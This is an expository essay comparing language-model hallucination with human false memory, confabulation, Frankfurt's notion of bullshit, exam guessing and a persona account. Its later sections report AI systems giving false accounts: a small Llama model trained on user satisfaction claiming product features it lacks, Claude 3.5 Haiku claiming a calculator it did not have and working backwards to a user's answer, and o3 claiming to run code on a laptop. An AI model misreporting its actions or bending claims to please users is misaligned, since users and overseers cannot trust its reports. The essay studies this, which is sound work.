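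Model errors also move towards what is typical. When models described Martin Monperrus's career, they kept the outline of an academic life and filled it with common details. But Bartlett's readers were distorting their memory of a story they had read, whereas a model can produce an equally plausible account of something that never appeared in its training text.

#### Words that were not on the list

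Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott produced false memories with lists of words in an experiment published in 1995. Students heard lists of 15 related words, each missing the most obvious one. For example, one list included "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". The students recalled the missing word for 55% of the lists. In a later recognition test, they said they had heard the missing words 81% of the time, compared with 79% for words that were on the lists. They often claimed to remember the moment they heard a missing word.

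This is close to knowledge overshadowing, in which a strong association produces an answer that the question rules out. In both cases the error is a likely word, and confidence is little help in detecting it. But the students were wrong only about whether they had heard "sleep" a few minutes earlier. They would not normally invent a word or a person in this way. Related words also create false memories in people, but in Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment with models, they made copying errors slightly less common.

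#### Witnesses who have to answer

In an experiment that Maria Zaragoza and colleagues published in 2001, participants watched part of a film and then answered questions about it, including some about events that had not happened. For example, the interviewer asked where a character had been bleeding, although he had not bled. Participants were told to guess if they had to. A week later, some of them remembered their guesses as part of the film, especially if the interviewer had confirmed those guesses at the time.

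In a 2008 study, Chrobak and Zaragoza showed people a film and then made them invent whole events that were not in it. Participants resisted strongly, and a week later they mostly rejected the inventions. After eight weeks, however, they included the invented events in their own accounts of the film about half the time.

A model that has to support a wrong "yes" or "no" also builds on its own invention, as GPT-4 did when it named a senator to match an earlier answer. Unlike the model, people in the human experiments objected to inventing answers, and what they invented changed their lasting memory. A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so its false answer affects only the text that follows.

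#### Confabulation after brain damage

Some people with brain damage produce false memories without intending to deceive. The neurologist Armin Schnider describes a 58-year-old patient who was convinced she had to leave the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was more than 30 years old. She was acting on a real memory from decades earlier.

Clinicians distinguish such *spontaneous* confabulation from the much more ordinary *provoked* kind, in which a person gives a false answer to a question that strains their memory. Michael Kopelman found in 1987 that healthy people who retold a story after a week made errors similar to those that patients with memory disorders made soon after hearing it.

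Schnider and others report that confabulating patients often say they don't know when asked about people or places that do not exist, so the common description of confabulation as filling gaps in memory does not fit many patients. Language models, by contrast, often answer as if the invented thing were real, as some did with the made-up terms in PhantomBench.

Healthy people who agree to make up answers can sound much like a language model. Marín collected 212 invented answers from one non-expert. The writer described GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with the same value, as a way of dividing a query among several machines. The writer described CRISPR, a gene-editing method, as a process that corrects protein folding. Both answers have the right form and come from a neighbouring subject. But the writer had been told to produce an answer, and another person might invent differently.

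#### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People sometimes claim knowledge they don't have, even without being pressed. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published a questionnaire that asks people how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, one in five of which is made up. Comparing people's claims about the real and made-up items separates what they know from their tendency to overclaim.

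Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The link remained even when people were warned that some terms were made up. The researchers also made some people feel more expert by giving them an easy geography quiz, and those people then claimed to know more towns that don't exist. This overclaiming may be a human counterpart of a knowledgeable model rarely declining to answer. But people in these studies only had to rate their familiarity with a term, which takes much less invention than writing a definition.

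The wording of a question also affects how people answer. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the Americans they surveyed gave an opinion on the nonexistent "Public Affairs Act". Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it. Kim and colleagues got a similar result when they told small models they could say "I don't know".

### Are hallucinations confabulations?

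These comparisons underlie a dispute over what to call a model's false answers. "Hallucination" suggests false perception, but a model answering from its parameters perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch argued in 2023 that "confabulation" is a better word. A person who confabulates gives a fluent false account without wishing to deceive or realising that it is false. This description seems to fit a model that names the wrong dissertation, though it leaves open what a model could realise.

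The main objection to calling a model's false answers confabulation is that confabulation is a symptom, which occurs when damage or strain disrupts a memory that normally keeps track of what is real. A base model that produces a plausible birthday is doing what it was trained to do, and it had no healthier state before. The word appeals because it suggests gap-filling, but that is the part that describes patients least well. It suits provoked confabulation in healthy people better, but then it means little more than a sincere wrong answer.

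### Are they bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter is really disguising "his enterprise".

Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They call output "soft" bullshit if it is merely indifferent to truth and "hard" bullshit if it also tries to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world. This label covers true answers as well as false ones, since the same process produces both. They are less sure whether the output is also hard bullshit, because that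 depends on whether a program can have intentions.

This describes pretraining fairly well but current chatbots less well, because developers now reward right answers during post-training, and some also train models to decline questions they tend to get wrong. A designer's aims also don't settle whether the finished system's answers depend on what it has learned.

#### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn that last point into a measurement. They take p, the probability that a model gives to a statement being true when asked in multiple-choice form, and y, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. If r is the correlation between the two, then

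Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

A model that sincerely asserts a false date it learned in training has a low index, because its claims follow its beliefs. A consistent liar also has a low index, because its claims are the opposite of its beliefs. The index approaches 1 only when claims and beliefs are unrelated.

Researchers tested small Llama models as shopping assistants. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the model received information showing that the cheapest product had it, lacked it or might have it. They compared a model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

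| Information given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The model's beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, did not become much less accurate, so the training mainly weakened the link between what the model could report and what it claimed.

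This is good evidence that training can make a model's claims less dependent on its information, but weaker evidence about made-up birthdays. The models were small and already old in 2025, and the reward favoured pleasing claims. The information was missing from the prompt, where the model could detect its absence. The "belief" in the index is also an answer from the model, so it may not capture everything the parameters hold.

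#### The calculator that was not there

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It gave a number and said it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers traced the features behind the answer, found no sign of a calculation, and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They described the reply as bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speaking without regard for the truth. When the problem required the square root of 0.64 instead, they could see the model compute the answer.

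In another version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from the user's answer and falsely reported a cosine of 0.8. The researchers warn that their method is incomplete and could have missed part of the computation.

People give false accounts of their own actions too. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed different pictures to the two halves of a patient's brain, which surgeons had separated. The half that controls speech saw a chicken claw, and the other half saw a snowy scene. That other half controls the left hand, which pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The example of Claude's calculator is similar because the explanation is what someone would plausibly say in that situation. Psychologists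 call the patient's explanation confabulation, so that word fits the calculator example about as well as "bullshit" does.

#### Do internal signs of ignorance count against indifference?

Many models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, or answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A system with no connection to truth would have no such signals, so they count against the claim that models are indifferent to truth by nature. But a model could have these signals and still be indifferent in how it answers, like a student who realises they haven't read the book and bluffs anyway, which is a standard example of bullshitting.

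Whether a model is indifferent to the truth depends on whether an internal signal that it can't answer a question changes what it says. The signal changed the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin. It did not when models answered impossible questions, even though their internal vectors had distinguished those questions from answerable ones. Indifference therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and it differs between models and between kinds of question. If a model has no usable signal that a particular date is missing, its wrong answer is closer to an honest mistake.

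### Are they an exam-taker's guesses?

Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who doesn't know the answer and writes something plausible because a blank earns no points. This comparison suggests a remedy, a stated penalty for wrong answers, which has had some success in tests. It also helps explain the three different birthdays, since a student guessing a date would have no reason to choose the same one each time.

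The comparison works less well outside the exam. A student who guesses usually knows it, and the examiner expects some guessing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday hasn't agreed to accept guesses and may not realize that the date is one. Base models guess too, so the exam comparison can explain why guessing persists after post-training but not why it begins. The models that did respond to a stated penalty still guessed far too often when the penalty was high, which a sensible student would not do.

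### Or is the model writing a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday would be like a novelist writing dialogue for an expert. The expert would know the date, so the novelist makes one up.

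This account explains well the false statements that nobody would reward. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and described making mistakes while copying from the screen. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People write such things about themselves, and they apparently carry over to the model's character. Claude's claim about using a calculator fits this pattern because a person who reports a cosine to several digits has normally used a calculator.

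Anthropic has also found some evidence inside the models, where a direction in their internal vectors is associated with hallucinating, much as other directions are with traits such as flattery. This direction becomes active before the reply begins and predicts how the model will behave. Anthropic reports that some models invent human life stories when researchers push them away from the Assistant character. If making things up is partly a trait of the character, post-training could give the Assistant a different trait, such as readily admitting ignorance.

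The account is much less informative about ordinary factual errors. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, may not have known better, or may have put the number there for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message. Only the last would count against their account. If a model gives a wrong date because its parameters lack the right one, it is like the author who didn't know better, and talk of a character adds little to that explanation.

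The account is also hard to refute. A mistake that a person might make counts as evidence for a human-like character, while a strange one, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, is attributed to the author's limited ability. Marks and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Researchers could test this by giving the same base model several characters that differ only in how readily they admit ignorance. If the character matters as much as Marks and colleagues suggest, the models should differ in how often they make up a birthday, though none would know more birthdays than the others.
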